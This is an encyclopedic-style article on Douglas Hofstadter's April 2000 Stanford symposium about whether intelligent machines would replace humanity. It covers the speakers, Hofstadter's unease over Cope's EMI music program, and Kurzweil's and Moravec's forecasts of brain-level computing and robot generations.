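# The April 2000 Stanford symposium "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?"

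## The meeting, its speakers and the ideas they argued about

"Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" was a free public symposium at Stanford University on Saturday, 1 April 2000. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, organised and moderated it, and eight people from computing, robotics, nanotechnology, astronomy and journalism spoke. They argued about whether machines would become more intelligent than humans within a century, and whether people should hold back research that might do them great harm. The subject was in the news. Two of the speakers, Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, had published books in 1999 predicting that machines would surpass human intelligence. A third, Bill Joy, had warned in his essay "Why the future doesn't need us" (*Wired*, April 2000) that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered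 species.

The meeting ran from 1 p.m. to 5:30 p.m. in room 200 of the Teaching Center on Stanford's Science and Engineering Quad. Its seven sponsors, all at the university, were the Symbolic Systems Program, the Center for the Study of Language and Information, the departments of computer science and philosophy, the Center for Computer-Assisted Research in the Humanities, Channel 51, and the business school's Futurist Club. Nobody seems to have made a proper count of the audience. The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, a report by a listener who drove 250 miles and took a seat at 11 a.m., puts the overflow crowd at 700 to 800. Another attendee, quoted in Miller's (2000) *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, guessed a couple of thousand, including people who wanted to get in but could not.

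Hofstadter had intended to sell a videotape of the symposium. Spike Jones, who stood near him before the start, reports in *Re: Event on April 1* (2000) overhearing his discomfort at the number of video cameras and pocket recorders in the room. TechNetCast, the webcasting arm of the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's*, later put the talks online in instalments. Transcripts of two talks are in circulation, one by Moravec and one by Kevin Kelly of *Wired*. The written evidence for the other talks is mostly what listeners noted or remembered in the following days. Mike Linksvayer (2000), in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, the fullest of these accounts, admits to drifting off during Kelly's talk from extreme thirst. Still, Linksvayer's summary of that talk agrees with the transcript on its conclusion and main examples, which is some reason to trust the account where no transcript exists.

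### The announcement

The advertised speakers changed as the symposium approached. On 19 March, Doug Jones (2000), in *Re: ANNOUNCE*, quoted a notice for a "Kurzweil/Moravec Symposium". By 27 March, Zero Powers (2000), in *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100?*, had forwarded to a mailing list a version with four primary speakers: Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and the computer scientist John Holland. *Spiritual Robots Symposium*, an advance item on the technology news site Slashdot, named only Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy.

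The full text survives because the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart forwarded it on 29 March under the heading *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (Engelbart, 2000). The list at the top has four primary speakers and four panel members, but the closing paragraph mentions "three main speakers and five additional panelists". Both add up to eight, so perhaps the organisers moved Holland from the panel to the main speakers and forgot to correct the paragraph. The Slashdot item would fit that, though it gave its three names only as examples.

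The organisers started from the two 1999 books, in which, they wrote, two distinguished computer scientists had independently proclaimed that computers would surpass people "intellectually and spiritually" in the coming century and replace them as evolution's highest product. They thought the scenarios surreal and often shocking, but insisted that the books were not the work of crackpots, since leading newspapers and magazines had reviewed them, often very favourably. According to the books, researchers in fields such as artificial life, nanotechnology and quantum computing were working, perhaps without realising it, to make themselves obsolete, with the help of ever smaller and faster computers.

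The organisers then asked whether thinking would take place at the speed of silicon, millions of times faster than in the brain, and whether today's children or grandchildren would be the last generation to know the human condition. They also asked whether immortality would replace mortality and whether separate personalities would blur into one another. They offered no answers, and invited the public to hear the experts debate and to join in during the final third of the programme.

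They also told readers to interpret the date as they wished, and at least one Slashdot commenter thought the symposium was an April Fool's joke, partly because there were no paper abstracts. Kelly later felt the need to state, in The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, that the question was serious.

### The nine people on the platform

Hofstadter was famous for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book on minds, mathematics and self-reference, and had since written about computer models of analogy and creativity.

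Kurzweil was more an inventor than a forecaster. The chairman who introduced him at the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), a separate public discussion of his work, credited him with the first machine to read print aloud to blind people and the first text-to-speech synthesiser. He published *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999. Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, had written *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. The full announcement describes him as founder of the university's Robotics Institute, while the version of 27 March describes him more modestly as "a pioneer of mobile robot research".

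Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, a large computer maker, so his warning came from inside the industry. Holland, a professor of computer science and psychology at the University of Michigan, had invented the genetic algorithm, a method of finding solutions by varying, recombining and selecting candidates, much as biological evolution does. John Koza had extended that method into genetic programming, in which the candidates are computer programs.

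Ralph Merkle worked on nanotechnology, here meaning proposals to build machines and materials atom by atom. The *Spring 2000 Foresight/IMM Senior Associates Gathering*, a programme from the Foresight Institute, which promotes the field, lists him as working at the company Zyvex and as a co-inventor of public key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. He had also won the 1998 Feynman Prize in Nanotechnology for theoretical work, according to Archipress' *Algorithms & human thought*, a page of links to the recordings.

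Frank Drake, a radio astronomer, headed the SETI Institute, which searches for signals from extraterrestrial civilisations, and had devised the Drake equation to estimate how many such civilisations exist. Kelly was editor-at-large of *Wired* and author of *Out of Control*, on the merging of biology and machines. According to the transcript, he told the audience that, unlike most of the panel, he was not a scientist or technologist and came mainly as a social observer (Kelly, 2000, *Spiritual Robots*).

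### The ideas in dispute

Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. After *t* years the number has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/2). Twenty years give ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase. A hundred years, the span in the symposium's title, would give fifty doublings and a factor of about 10^15, or a million billion. People often apply the law loosely to computing speed per dollar, and the forecasts at Stanford depended on that looser version. In his talk, transcribed in organism.earth's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, Moravec said his robots needed about a thousand MIPS (millions of instructions per second) to map a room in three dimensions, which had been out of reach through all of the 1980s and most of the 1990s. Kurzweil went further, if Linksvayer remembered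 correctly, and spoke of "double exponential" growth, in which the doubling time itself gets shorter. These are patterns in an industry's record, not laws of nature, so a forecast to 2100 has to assume that they, or some successor to them, continue.

The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and further change becomes too fast to foresee. The reasoning is that people already use computers to design better computers, and if machines became better designers than people, each generation could design a more capable one in less time than the last took. The organisers had this feedback in mind when they wrote of "bootstrapping, leapfrogging, positive-feedback progress", but the word "singularity" does not appear in their announcement or the two transcripts. The term was already in use among people close to the panel. The Foresight Institute called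 its spring 2000 gathering "Confronting Singularity", and Merkle and Joy were on the programme.

Uploading means copying the working pattern of a brain into a computer so that the mind continues there. Moravec called it "full downloads", and both terms appear in the announcement. The idea depends on seeing a mind as a pattern that could in principle run on something other than brain cells. Linksvayer recalled either Kurzweil or Moravec comparing a mind to a pattern in a river, which can last for a long time although the water is always changing. Someone who thinks that a mind is inseparable from its living body will expect uploading to produce a copy at best, and perhaps nothing with a mind at all. Moravec also mentioned the practical attraction that a person who had become non-biological would have nothing to fear from an engineered disease.

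A self-replicating machine can build copies of itself, and in 2000 the phrase usually meant a machine of molecular size. Machines that small would have to work in enormous numbers to make a useful object, and the obvious way to get that many is to have them multiply. Their number would double repeatedly, as in Moore's law, but each doubling might take far less than two years. Forty doublings turn one machine into a trillion. The fear is that the machines would not stop multiplying. A passage in the *Information Technology Symposium* compares this to cancer, which begins with a cell that has lost the ability to stop dividing and passes the fault to its descendants. By this argument, a non-biological cancer would be worse because the machines would be physically stronger than cells and could survive a wider range of temperatures.

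The word "spiritual" came from Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, whose title he had already used for a 1997 talk at MIT in a series on God and computers. In the announcement, the word has little to do with religion. It means that machines would be "not only deeply creative but deeply emotive", with the inner depth that people suppose only they have. Kurzweil argued in the *Information Technology Symposium* that such machines would claim to be conscious and would be intelligent enough to convince at least many of the people who met them. This prediction about what people will believe leaves open whether the machines would feel anything, and Kurzweil expected some philosophers to keep denying that they did. Kelly used "spiritual" to describe the experience of people who meet an intelligence unlike their own. When an audience member asked about religion, Joy, as Linksvayer paraphrased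 him, pointed to the biologist E. O. Wilson's suggestion that all beliefs, including spiritual ones, might have a physical explanation.

### The afternoon's programme

Hofstadter opened the symposium, the eight speakers then gave their talks, and a panel discussion with audience questions took up the rest of the time. The talks were short, with Kelly's lasting thirteen minutes. Moravec skipped some of his slides to save time. He seems to have taken questions during his talk, because he responds to remarks that do not appear in the transcript.

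Kurzweil spoke first and Joy second, but the sources disagree about who came next. The Integrity Papers' listener, writing four days after the event, put Holland before Moravec. A notice of the recordings, which Tripathi (2000) circulated in June in *14.0069 spiritual robots replace us?*, lists Moravec before Holland. The transcript of Moravec's talk suggests that he spoke before Holland. He begins with a retort to the previous speaker's "closing comments", then turns at once to the danger of terrorists using new technologies and cites Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whom Joy had quoted in *Wired*. He seems to be replying to Joy. Holland, a soft-spoken sceptic about machine intelligence, is a much less likely target.

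Kelly spoke next. TechNetCast numbered his talk as the sixth part of its series, and Steven (2000), in *Stanford Spiritual Robots Webcast*, reported that Hofstadter's introduction was the first part, which leaves four places between them for the primary speakers. Kelly also told the audience that Drake had yet to speak. The listener and the June notice both give the last three speakers as Drake, Merkle and Koza.

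Christine Peterson, the Foresight Institute's director, had warned members beforehand that things might get heated and asked them to help keep the tone friendly. Accounts of the mood differed. Linksvayer did not find the atmosphere contentious at all, while the Integrity Papers' listener remembered that Joy and Merkle, who sat side by side for most of the day, clashed several times without either conceding.

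Linksvayer found the opening talks by Kurzweil and Moravec dull, but their contributions to the discussion more insightful than anyone else's. Linksvayer thought the symposium had contained two debates. One was about how soon machines would reach human-level intelligence. Kurzweil and Moravec expected it soon, and Holland and Koza did not. The other was about Joy's proposal of relinquishment, an agreement to give up research into technologies judged too dangerous. Merkle and Moravec opposed it with support from Kurzweil, and Joy had some support from Koza. A person could consistently combine either view on timing with either view on relinquishment, because the engineered germs that Joy talked about most, by Linksvayer's account, could be made without intelligent machines.

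## Why Hofstadter called the meeting and how he chose the panel

Hofstadter believed that a machine could in principle have a mind, but he thought such machines were a very long way off and disliked the idea of their arriving soon. In the five years before the symposium, a program that wrote music shook his confidence that they were so distant, and then Kurzweil and Moravec published their forecasts. His own writings and interviews record his views before the meeting. The written evidence of what he told the Stanford audience comes from listeners' memories.

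### Minds as patterns

In *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test*, Hofstadter (1981) has Sandy, a philosophy student, argue to two doubtful friends that machines could think. A machine passes the test, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing, if a judge conversing by text cannot tell it from a person. Sandy points out that several billion people think with physically different brains, yet nobody can claim to think more genuinely than anyone else. Sandy concludes that the abstract pattern of activity is what matters, and that if the same pattern appeared in some new material, there would be no good reason to deny that thinking was going on there too.

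Pat, a biology student, mostly grants this but asks how anyone could know that the pattern was the same. Sandy answers that the Turing test would reveal it. Chris, who studies physics, objects that the test examines the machine only from the outside, and Sandy replies that people know each other's thoughts only from the outside too. The friends also argue about a simulated hurricane, which makes nobody wet. Sandy says it would drench any simulated people inside it, and that people recognise even real hurricanes by a pattern of effects, since there is no "hurricane soul" in the middle.

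Sandy is a character, but Hofstadter held much the same view. In *Sounds Like Bach*, an essay about the music program, he wrote that he had long been convinced that people might be machines. The argument has a gap, though, because the several billion brains are all made of the same kind of living tissue, so their differences do not show that the tissue is unimportant. Someone who thinks the chemistry of nerve cells matters can agree that all brains think and still deny that silicon could.

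In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter predicted that music programs would produce no new kinds of beauty "for a long time", and he scorned the idea of a cheap mail-order box that could turn out new pieces by Chopin or Bach. A program that could do that, he wrote, would have to make its own way through the world and feel what it was like to be alive. According to *Can Computers Compose?*, a 1996 UC Santa Cruz press release for a public debate, he speculated in the early 1980s that a program would need full human intelligence, and even consciousness, to compose deep music or become world chess champion.

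By the late 1990s, computers had beaten the world chess champion and written music that some listeners found moving, all without anything like a human mind. The music upset Hofstadter much more than the chess, which he seems to have taken calmly. An old copy of Wikipedia's *Douglas Hofstadter* quotes him as calling the success of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue against Garry Kasparov a "watershed event" that had nothing to do with computers becoming intelligent. The newspaper article it cites is from February 1996, when Deep Blue had won a single game; it won a match the following year.

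### Cope's music program

David Cope, a composer at the University of California, Santa Cruz, began work on Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, in the early 1980s, when he was stuck on a commissioned opera. The program was working by 1987. Its user chooses pieces by one composer that are alike in tempo, range and orchestration. EMI then searches them for the composer's "signatures", short patterns that recur across the pieces. It cuts the music into fragments and recombines them into a new piece that keeps the signatures.

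Hofstadter reduced the method to chopping up music and reassembling it under two rules, which he compared to the two ways of solving a jigsaw puzzle. Each voice has to flow from one note to the next much as it does in the originals, just as the edges of neighbouring pieces have to fit. Each fragment also has to sit at a similar place in the whole, just as a piece of sky belongs with the rest of the sky. He thought neither rule very impressive alone but found them powerful together. He admitted that if he had only read about the design, he would have paid it little or no attention.

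In the spring of 1995, however, he came across a Chopin-style mazurka by EMI that Cope had printed in a book. In another version of the essay, Hofstadter says he knew all 50 or 60 of Chopin's mazurkas very well and was sure nobody could fool him. He played EMI's piece several times at the piano, with growing confusion. It had a few small flaws, but it was new, slightly nostalgic and a little Polish in feeling, and he would not have doubted its expressiveness if someone had told him a person wrote it.

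Hofstadter then lectured on EMI around the United States and Canada and tested his audiences. He usually began with a handful of short two-voice pieces, telling listeners that at least one was by Bach and at least one by EMI. About two-thirds identified the real Bach correctly, and those who got it wrong were not always the less sophisticated listeners. If only a third of an audience could hear the difference and everyone else guessed between the two labels, half of the guessers would be expected to be right, so the share of correct answers would still be 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3. This calculation is rough, since he played more than two pieces, but it suggests that many listeners could not tell the difference.

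Hofstadter got a more striking result with mazurkas at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York. The audience heard one by Chopin and one by EMI, and nearly all the composition and music-theory faculty got them the wrong way round. Kala Pierson, a student, wrote to him that she and most of her friends had made the same mistake, and that the audience gasped when he gave the answer. Listeners did worse than they would have by guessing, so something in the pieces must have misled them. But the test used only one pair of pieces, and an untypical Chopin mazurka could have had the same effect.

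A third test took place at the University of Oregon in October 1997. According to George Johnson of the *New York Times* (1997), in an article reposted as *Silicon Bach*, the pianist Winifred Kerner played three pieces in Bach's style: one by Bach, one by EMI and one by her husband Steven Larson, who taught music theory there. The audience decided that Larson's piece was the computer's and that EMI's was genuine Bach. Johnson doesn't give a count of the votes. Hofstadter, who presided, told Johnson that three seconds of EMI sounded like Bach to him but that twenty or thirty seconds made no sense, like random lines from a Keats sonnet. His judgement is harsher than the Eastman professors' votes would suggest, since they had presumably listened for more than thirty seconds.

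Hofstadter was troubled that a mechanism "thousands if not millions of times simpler" than a brain could apparently produce music, which he had always taken as a message sent directly from one soul to another. In his gloomier moods, he concluded that either Chopin, music or the human mind was much shallower than he had thought. He called the last possibility the ultimate affront to human dignity. He was surprised that hardly anyone at his lectures seemed worried.

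Hofstadter wrote this essay about 25 years after his 1979 book, and so after the symposium. A related essay, "Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye – and Doing My Best Not to Flinch", appeared in one of Cope's books in 2001. ("Emmy" is how Cope pronounced EMI, and it later became the program's name.) But Hofstadter was uneasy before 2000. In the 1996 Santa Cruz press release, he was already wondering whether composing was as emotionally profound as he had always imagined, and in 1997 he told Johnson that he was "baffled and troubled".

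Hofstadter defended his view by pointing out that EMI had no style of its own and depended on composers who did. He added that it lacked a "motivating core", the desires and feelings that people acquire from a lifetime in the world. Cope replied that human composers also seldom invent new sounds and mostly recombine what they have heard. He had noticed, too, that people who were moved by EMI's music would no longer admit it once they learned where it came from, and he concluded that the meaning of a piece comes largely from the listener. If that is right, the listening tests are little evidence of how deep Chopin was. They are alarming only to someone who thinks, as Hofstadter did, that the feeling people hear in a piece must first have been in its composer.

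### From computer creativity to spiritual robots

In the autumn of 1997, as a visiting professor at Stanford, Hofstadter organised five public symposia on the question "Are Computers Approaching Human-Level Creativity?" According to *Human vs Computer Creativity*, Indiana University's archive of the recordings, he had been struck by claims that computers were close to human-level intelligence and was highly sceptical of them. The first four symposia dealt with chess and Go, language, humour, and music, and the last tried to answer the general question. About 200 people came to each except the evening on humour, which featured the comedian Steve Martin and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and drew about 700. The music symposium took a whole weekend and included a two-hour concert at which the audience voted on which unidentified pieces were by the composing program EMI.

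Hofstadter planned these meetings as contests between supporters and critics. Stanford News Service's *Frontiers of computer intelligence subject of symposia*, a release from that October, lists Monroe Newborn, who argued that programs like Deep Blue think when they play, alongside Eliot Hearst. Hearst was a psychologist and former captain of the US Chess Olympic Team who had written critically about computer chess. Ashwin Ram, who claimed that a program could "understand" science fiction stories, was to face a cognitive scientist and a professor of English. In each case the speakers were to discuss whether the program reproduced human thought in some deep way or reached similar results through tricks.

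Two years later the claims were larger, with Kurzweil and Moravec writing about whole minds in machines. In the announcement that Engelbart forwarded, the organisers asked whether people would soon "pass the spiritual baton to software minds". The two forecasters argued largely from the growth of computing power, while EMI had made Hofstadter wonder whether the things he valued most needed much computing. Each worry makes the other worse, because if a mind needed a thousand times less computing than people had assumed, Moore's law would put it within reach about twenty years earlier. If it needed a million times less, it would be within reach about forty years earlier. Hofstadter is not known to have made this calculation, but he had reason to take the books more seriously than a confident sceptic would have.

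Hofstadter first held a smaller symposium on such predictions at Indiana University in 1999. The evidence for it is thin. Wikipedia mentions it in one sentence, and the listener whose report appears in The Integrity Papers describes the Stanford meeting as the second in an impromptu series, which would fit if the Indiana meeting was the first and the 1997 symposia did not count. Hofstadter was still a sceptic in 1999, when he critically examined a number of much-praised AI projects in an Indiana seminar called "AI: Hope and Hype".

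### His opening remarks

As the listener remembered it, Hofstadter told the Stanford audience that he had organised the day for selfish reasons. He was looking for a theory that would make sense of scientific discoveries and human experience together. The listener calls this theory a "grail", which may make the aim sound grander than Hofstadter did. His real question for the symposium was "Who will be 'we' in '93?", meaning 2093, 2493 or any other year that kept the rhyme.

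In a message the following day, Ken Clements, who was also there, recalled the question as "Who will be we in 2100?" (quoted in Max More, 2000, *Re: Hofstadter Symposium (and ExI follow-up)*). Both versions mean the same thing, but the rhyming one is probably closer to what Hofstadter said, because a listener is more likely to forget a rhyme than to invent one. More ran the Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to transcend human limits. He had talked with Hofstadter the day before the symposium and urged him to address personal identity. It is unclear whether this influenced the opening.

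The question in the symposium's title presupposes that robots and people are separate groups. If a mind is a pattern, as Hofstadter believed, a machine with the right pattern might be one of "us", and its descendants might be ours in the way that grandchildren are. A world without human bodies could then be a continuation of humanity, but it could equally be a world of machines that, like EMI, produced all the outward signs of an inner life and had none. According to Clements, the discussion became interesting when Moravec began to talk about the philosophy of identity.

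Hofstadter also used two cartoons. In one, a fish tells another that life out of water is a crazy idea because nothing could breathe there, while just outside the picture a frog hops onto land saying "ribbit, ribbit". In the other, a scientist asks how a silicon device could possibly think, while just outside the picture an automaton from the year 2150 says "robot, robot". The joke in both is that the speaker mistakes the conditions of its own life for the conditions of all life. The cartoons show that being unable to imagine something is poor evidence against it, but they leave open whether silicon can think, because frogs are real and the automaton is fictional.

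### Whom he left out

The witnesses agree that Hofstadter admitted stacking the panel, but they differ on how he did it. Clements understood him to mean that he had invited nobody from the anti-technology movement, which left Joy to represent that side alone. Two days later, Linksvayer corrected this, saying that Hofstadter had left out people who believe that intelligence requires a biological brain. According to the listener's vaguer account, Hofstadter chose people who already assumed that many kinds of systems could have or imitate something like sentience, because he did not want a debate on whether machines could be conscious.

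Linksvayer's version is more convincing than Clements's. The listener's report supports it, and it fits the cartoons, which mock the view that Linksvayer says was missing. Clements's version also fits poorly with the programme, since Joy, who wanted to give up whole lines of research, was one of the main speakers. Joy did not oppose technology in general, and had helped found a computer company. His fear of intelligent machines assumed that they were possible, so he could meet Hofstadter's condition and still be the most alarmed speaker.

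The missing view had serious defenders. Linksvayer mentions John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, across the bay from Stanford. In the *Information Technology Symposium*, Kurzweil caricatures such people as insisting that nothing can be conscious unless it squirts neurotransmitters or runs on proteins built from DNA. They think a program can copy the pattern of thought without producing thought, much as Pat and Chris say of the hurricane. None of the eight speakers was a philosopher or a neuroscientist, although the philosophy department co-sponsored the event.

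There was a practical case for leaving these critics out, since a dispute over whether machines can think at all might have used up most of the afternoon. But the choice limits what anyone can infer from the panel. Hofstadter's rule for invitations would have given him eight people who accepted the possibility of machine intelligence whether or not it was possible, so their agreement is not evidence for it. Their disagreements over timing and danger are more informative, because he does not seem to have required one answer on either. Even on those questions, the eight were not a fair sample of expert opinion, since he had built the programme around two authors known for bold forecasts.

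As the crowd was leaving, the listener asked Hofstadter whether he had found what he was looking for. He said he had heard nothing new that day that brought him closer to his theory, but he was still hopeful and searching.

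## Kurzweil and Moravec: machines will match human minds within decades

Kurzweil and Moravec both expected an affordable computer to have the raw power of a human brain in the 2020s, and machines with human abilities to follow. To build those machines, Kurzweil wanted engineers to study the brain and copy its methods, whereas Moravec wanted them to start by selling robot vacuum cleaners and keep improving them.

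Moravec's talk survives in a transcript, but listeners' notes on Kurzweil's are thin. Moravec, who spoke later, said that Kurzweil had covered nearly everything he would have said, except how machine intelligence would develop. *The Human Machine Merger* (Kurzweil, 2001), a talk Kurzweil gave to computer-graphics specialists in July 2000, three months after the symposium, goes through the argument using the same brain estimate as his 1999 book. It is the closest guide to what he probably said at Stanford.

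### Kurzweil's argument from computing power

Kurzweil began with a chart of 49 well-known machines, from the punch-card equipment of the 1890 US census to a new personal computer. Computing power had grown exponentially throughout, even though the technology had changed four times, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and finally chips. Moore's law describes only the chips. Engineers had shrunk vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller without losing the vacuum, and then transistors, which work quite differently, replaced them.

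Kurzweil expected something similar when chips reached their limit. Intel managers on a panel with him had estimated that this would happen in 12 to 15 years, when the smallest features would be only a few atoms wide. He suggested that three-dimensional circuitry, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would replace flat chips. He said that a one-inch cube of it would be a million times as powerful as a brain.

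Exponential growth usually stops when a resource runs out, as it does for rabbits in Australia. Kurzweil raised that example himself, and replied that a new technology had always taken over in time. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave an example from the chip industry. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on chips were approaching three micrometres, experienced engineers wrote that progress would soon end. The industry then solved the problems with methods that had existed in research laboratories for years, and progress sped up. Similar warnings appeared in 1996. This history is a good reason to distrust any particular prediction that progress is about to end, but a weaker reason to expect the next technology to take over on schedule, because it has to be both ready and cheap when the old one stalls.

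Kurzweil also thought the growth was getting faster. He estimated that computing power doubled every three years at the start of the 20th century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2000. He got the last figure from Moore's law. If a chip holds twice as many transistors after two years and they run twice as fast, its power has quadrupled, which is one doubling a year. He attributed the acceleration to feedback, because people invest more in improving computers as computers become better value.

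This part of the case was fairly new. In *Turing's Prophecy*, a talk from June 1995, Kurzweil (2001) had described the same century of machines as essentially a straight line on a logarithmic chart, with a doubling every 18 months throughout. Moravec's figures support Kurzweil's later view that the doubling time has shortened. Moravec found a thousandfold gain between 1900 and 1940, or one doubling every four years, and a millionfold gain between 1940 and 1980, or one every two years.

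Kurzweil then estimated what a brain does. He took 100 billion neurons, gave each 1,000 connections, and assumed that each connection performs 200 calculations a second:

10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, or 20 billion MIPS.

He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing by about 2020. The date depends heavily on the acceleration. A high-end desktop computer in 2000 ran at about 1,000 MIPS, so desktops had to become 20 million times as powerful, which takes a little over 24 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would happen in 2024. Reaching that level by 2020 requires an average doubling time of about ten months.

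### Copying the brain's methods

Kurzweil accepted that this much computing would not automatically produce human intelligence, and said that the software and the knowledge in it were equally important. Moravec told the Stanford audience that Kurzweil's plan was to reverse-engineer the brain by studying it, simulating its neurons or variations on them, or even doing "full downloads". Kurzweil had charts showing that brain scanners were improving exponentially in speed and resolution. In the *Information Technology Symposium*, he said that the techniques for replicating a brain already existed, and that only the miniaturisation and computing power were missing, both of which would arrive within a few decades on current trends.

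Kurzweil often compared such projects to reading the human genome. When that work began, sceptics calculated that it would take 10,000 years at the existing speed. By his figures, the cost of reading one "letter" fell in ten years from $12 to less than a tenth of a cent, halving about every nine months. The comparison supports his argument about speed, but it doesn't show that scanning a brain would lead to understanding it. The genome is a string in a four-letter alphabet, and the project's task was to read it. Someone with a perfect scan of a brain would still have to work out which details matter, or else simulate all of them, which would take much more computing power. Holland made a related complaint that afternoon about the lack of theory.

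Kurzweil had a general reply to people who thought such things were a century away. When a Nobel laureate told him that self-replicating machines of molecular size would take at least 100 years, he agreed that they would take 100 years at the current rate of progress. But he believed that the rate doubled every decade, so the work would take only 25 years. His calculation applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. The first ten years count as 20 years of progress at the current rate, the next ten as 40, and the five after that as 40. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the answer is about 30 years, which barely weakens his argument.

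The bigger problem is Kurzweil's unit of progress. Anyone can count transistors, but he measured how long "paradigm shifts" took, from the first cells to the World Wide Web. He pointed out that doubling or quadrupling any of these periods would barely change the plot, which is true because they range from billions of years to a few years. But this does not answer the complaint that he chose which events to count, and people can list far more events from the recent past than from the distant past.

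### Moravec's robots that pay their way

Moravec told the Stanford audience that people had wanted mechanical servants since at least the 1920s, but computers had automated paperwork while people still did the cleaning and carrying. Factory robots of the 1960s followed signals from buried wires. Those of the 1980s used wall markers or special programming for each route, and needed a specialist to install them. Few customers wanted them. Paying someone the minimum wage to push a cleaning machine around, for example, was much cheaper than calling in a specialist for every new room.

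Moravec's remedy was a robot that could map its own surroundings. In 1979 the Stanford Cart, an experimental vehicle, took five hours to cross 30 metres of cluttered room and mapped about thirty things. By 2000, a robot with 1,000 MIPS could use stereoscopic cameras to build a three-dimensional map of hundreds of thousands of points and update it about once a second. Research robots with two-dimensional maps got lost or stuck about once a day, and Moravec estimated that three-dimensional maps would extend that interval to months. The difference mattered commercially because, as Moravec wrote in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (December 2000), customers routinely rejected robots that worked perfectly for a month and then fell down the stairs or rolled over someone's feet, but forgave a machine that lasted six months.

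Moravec expected industrial vehicles with such maps within five years. An ordinary worker would lead one along its route once, and it would remember the way. A robot vacuum cleaner for the home would follow before 2010. The owner would unpack it and switch it on, and it would explore the house and then clean when nobody was in. It would return to a docking station to recharge and empty itself, and someone would clear the dustbin about once a month. If millions of people bought one, manufacturers would have the money and the motive to add arms, and then to build a "universal robot" that could do many chores with different programs. He thought this might happen as soon as 2010.

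Confident forecasts about AI were not new. Kurzweil recalled in 1995 that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Moravec blamed falling budgets for the long disappointment with robots. According to *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), a summary of a chapter of *Robot*, AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s but $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. Computing power per dollar rose as fast as budgets shrank, so AI programs were stuck at about 1 MIPS for thirty years. After 1990 the researchers' computers stopped getting cheaper and became more powerful, and soon they were reading text, recognising speech and steering vehicles across the country.

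The timing fits Moravec's explanation well, but methods changed too. In his 1998 paper, he noted that the 1-MIPS programs were finely crafted by hand, while the 100-MIPS programs increasingly learned their settings from examples. He thought faster computers made this learning possible. Someone else could give more of the credit to the people who worked out how to make programs learn, and would then expect later progress to depend on new ideas as well as new chips.

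### What each generation of robot would add

Moravec foresaw four generations of universal robot. In the talk, he compared the first with a lizard and the second with a mouse. In the December article, he also compared the third with a monkey and the fourth with a human, and gave each generation's computing power. The last two columns of the table below follow from his figures.

| Generation | Comparison | MIPS | Doublings since the previous generation | Years at 18 months per doubling |
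|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 5,000 | – | – |
| Second | Mouse | 100,000 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million | 5.6 | 8.5 |
| Fourth | Human | 100 million | 4.3 | 6.5 |

A first-generation robot only runs its application program. It can do almost any simple chore, but if something happens that the programmer did not foresee, it does the job badly or not at all.

The second generation can learn from experience. Each step in its program has alternatives, such as gripping a handle from above or from below. Separate "conditioning modules" send a good signal when, for instance, the robot finishes quickly, and a bad one when it breaks something. The robot gradually favours the alternatives that led to good signals. An owner could also send a bad signal by telling the robot not to do something again.

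Learning this way is slow and can damage furniture, so the third generation practises in a simulation first. The simulator represents the shapes, weights, names and usual purposes of things, and what people and other robots want and feel. When a real action turns out differently from the simulation, the robot corrects the simulator. It can also learn by imitation. Moravec told the audience that the robot should know its owner likes to watch *The X-Files*, and that the owner could have a simple conversation with it about its plans for the day. In the article, when someone asks a robot why there are candles on the table, it replies that its owner likes candlelit dinners and it likes to please its owner. Moravec called this "a kind of consciousness", though one confined to concrete things and people in the robot's work area.

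The fourth generation adds a program that reasons abstractly. Such programs had existed since the 1950s, but their symbols meant nothing without a human to interpret them. A medical diagnosis program, for example, needs a doctor to enter the symptoms and carry out the treatment. In Moravec's design, the simulator interprets the symbols. The robot draws an abstract description from the simulator, reasons about it, and then simulates acting on its conclusion to see whether it works.

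Moravec allowed about ten years between the first two generations and thirty or forty for the whole development. According to the table, the computing power for the fourth generation would be ready about 21 years after the first. His longer schedule leaves time for people to design and sell the machines, and he expected the simulators alone to occupy thousands of programmers.

Moravec liked this route because it required no great theory of intelligence. Animals had evolved in small steps, each of which could survive, and engineers could follow the same path with the history of animal brains as a guide. He calculated that the memory of large computers had grown as much in each decade as the largest nervous systems had in each hundred million years, which is ten million times as fast. Evolution does show that small improvements can lead to human intelligence, but not that customers will pay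 for each of them. People might be content with an excellent vacuum cleaner, and making it quieter and cheaper does not bring it any closer to reasoning.

### From a guppy to a human

Moravec based his animal comparisons on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement in about a million small regions of the image, roughly ten times a second. From his work on robot vision, Moravec knew that a computer needed about 100 instructions for one such detection:

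1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated its computing power at 100 million MIPS. Somebody at Stanford seems to have asked about the comparison, and he said he had chosen a guppy for 1,000 MIPS after working hard to find an animal of the right size.

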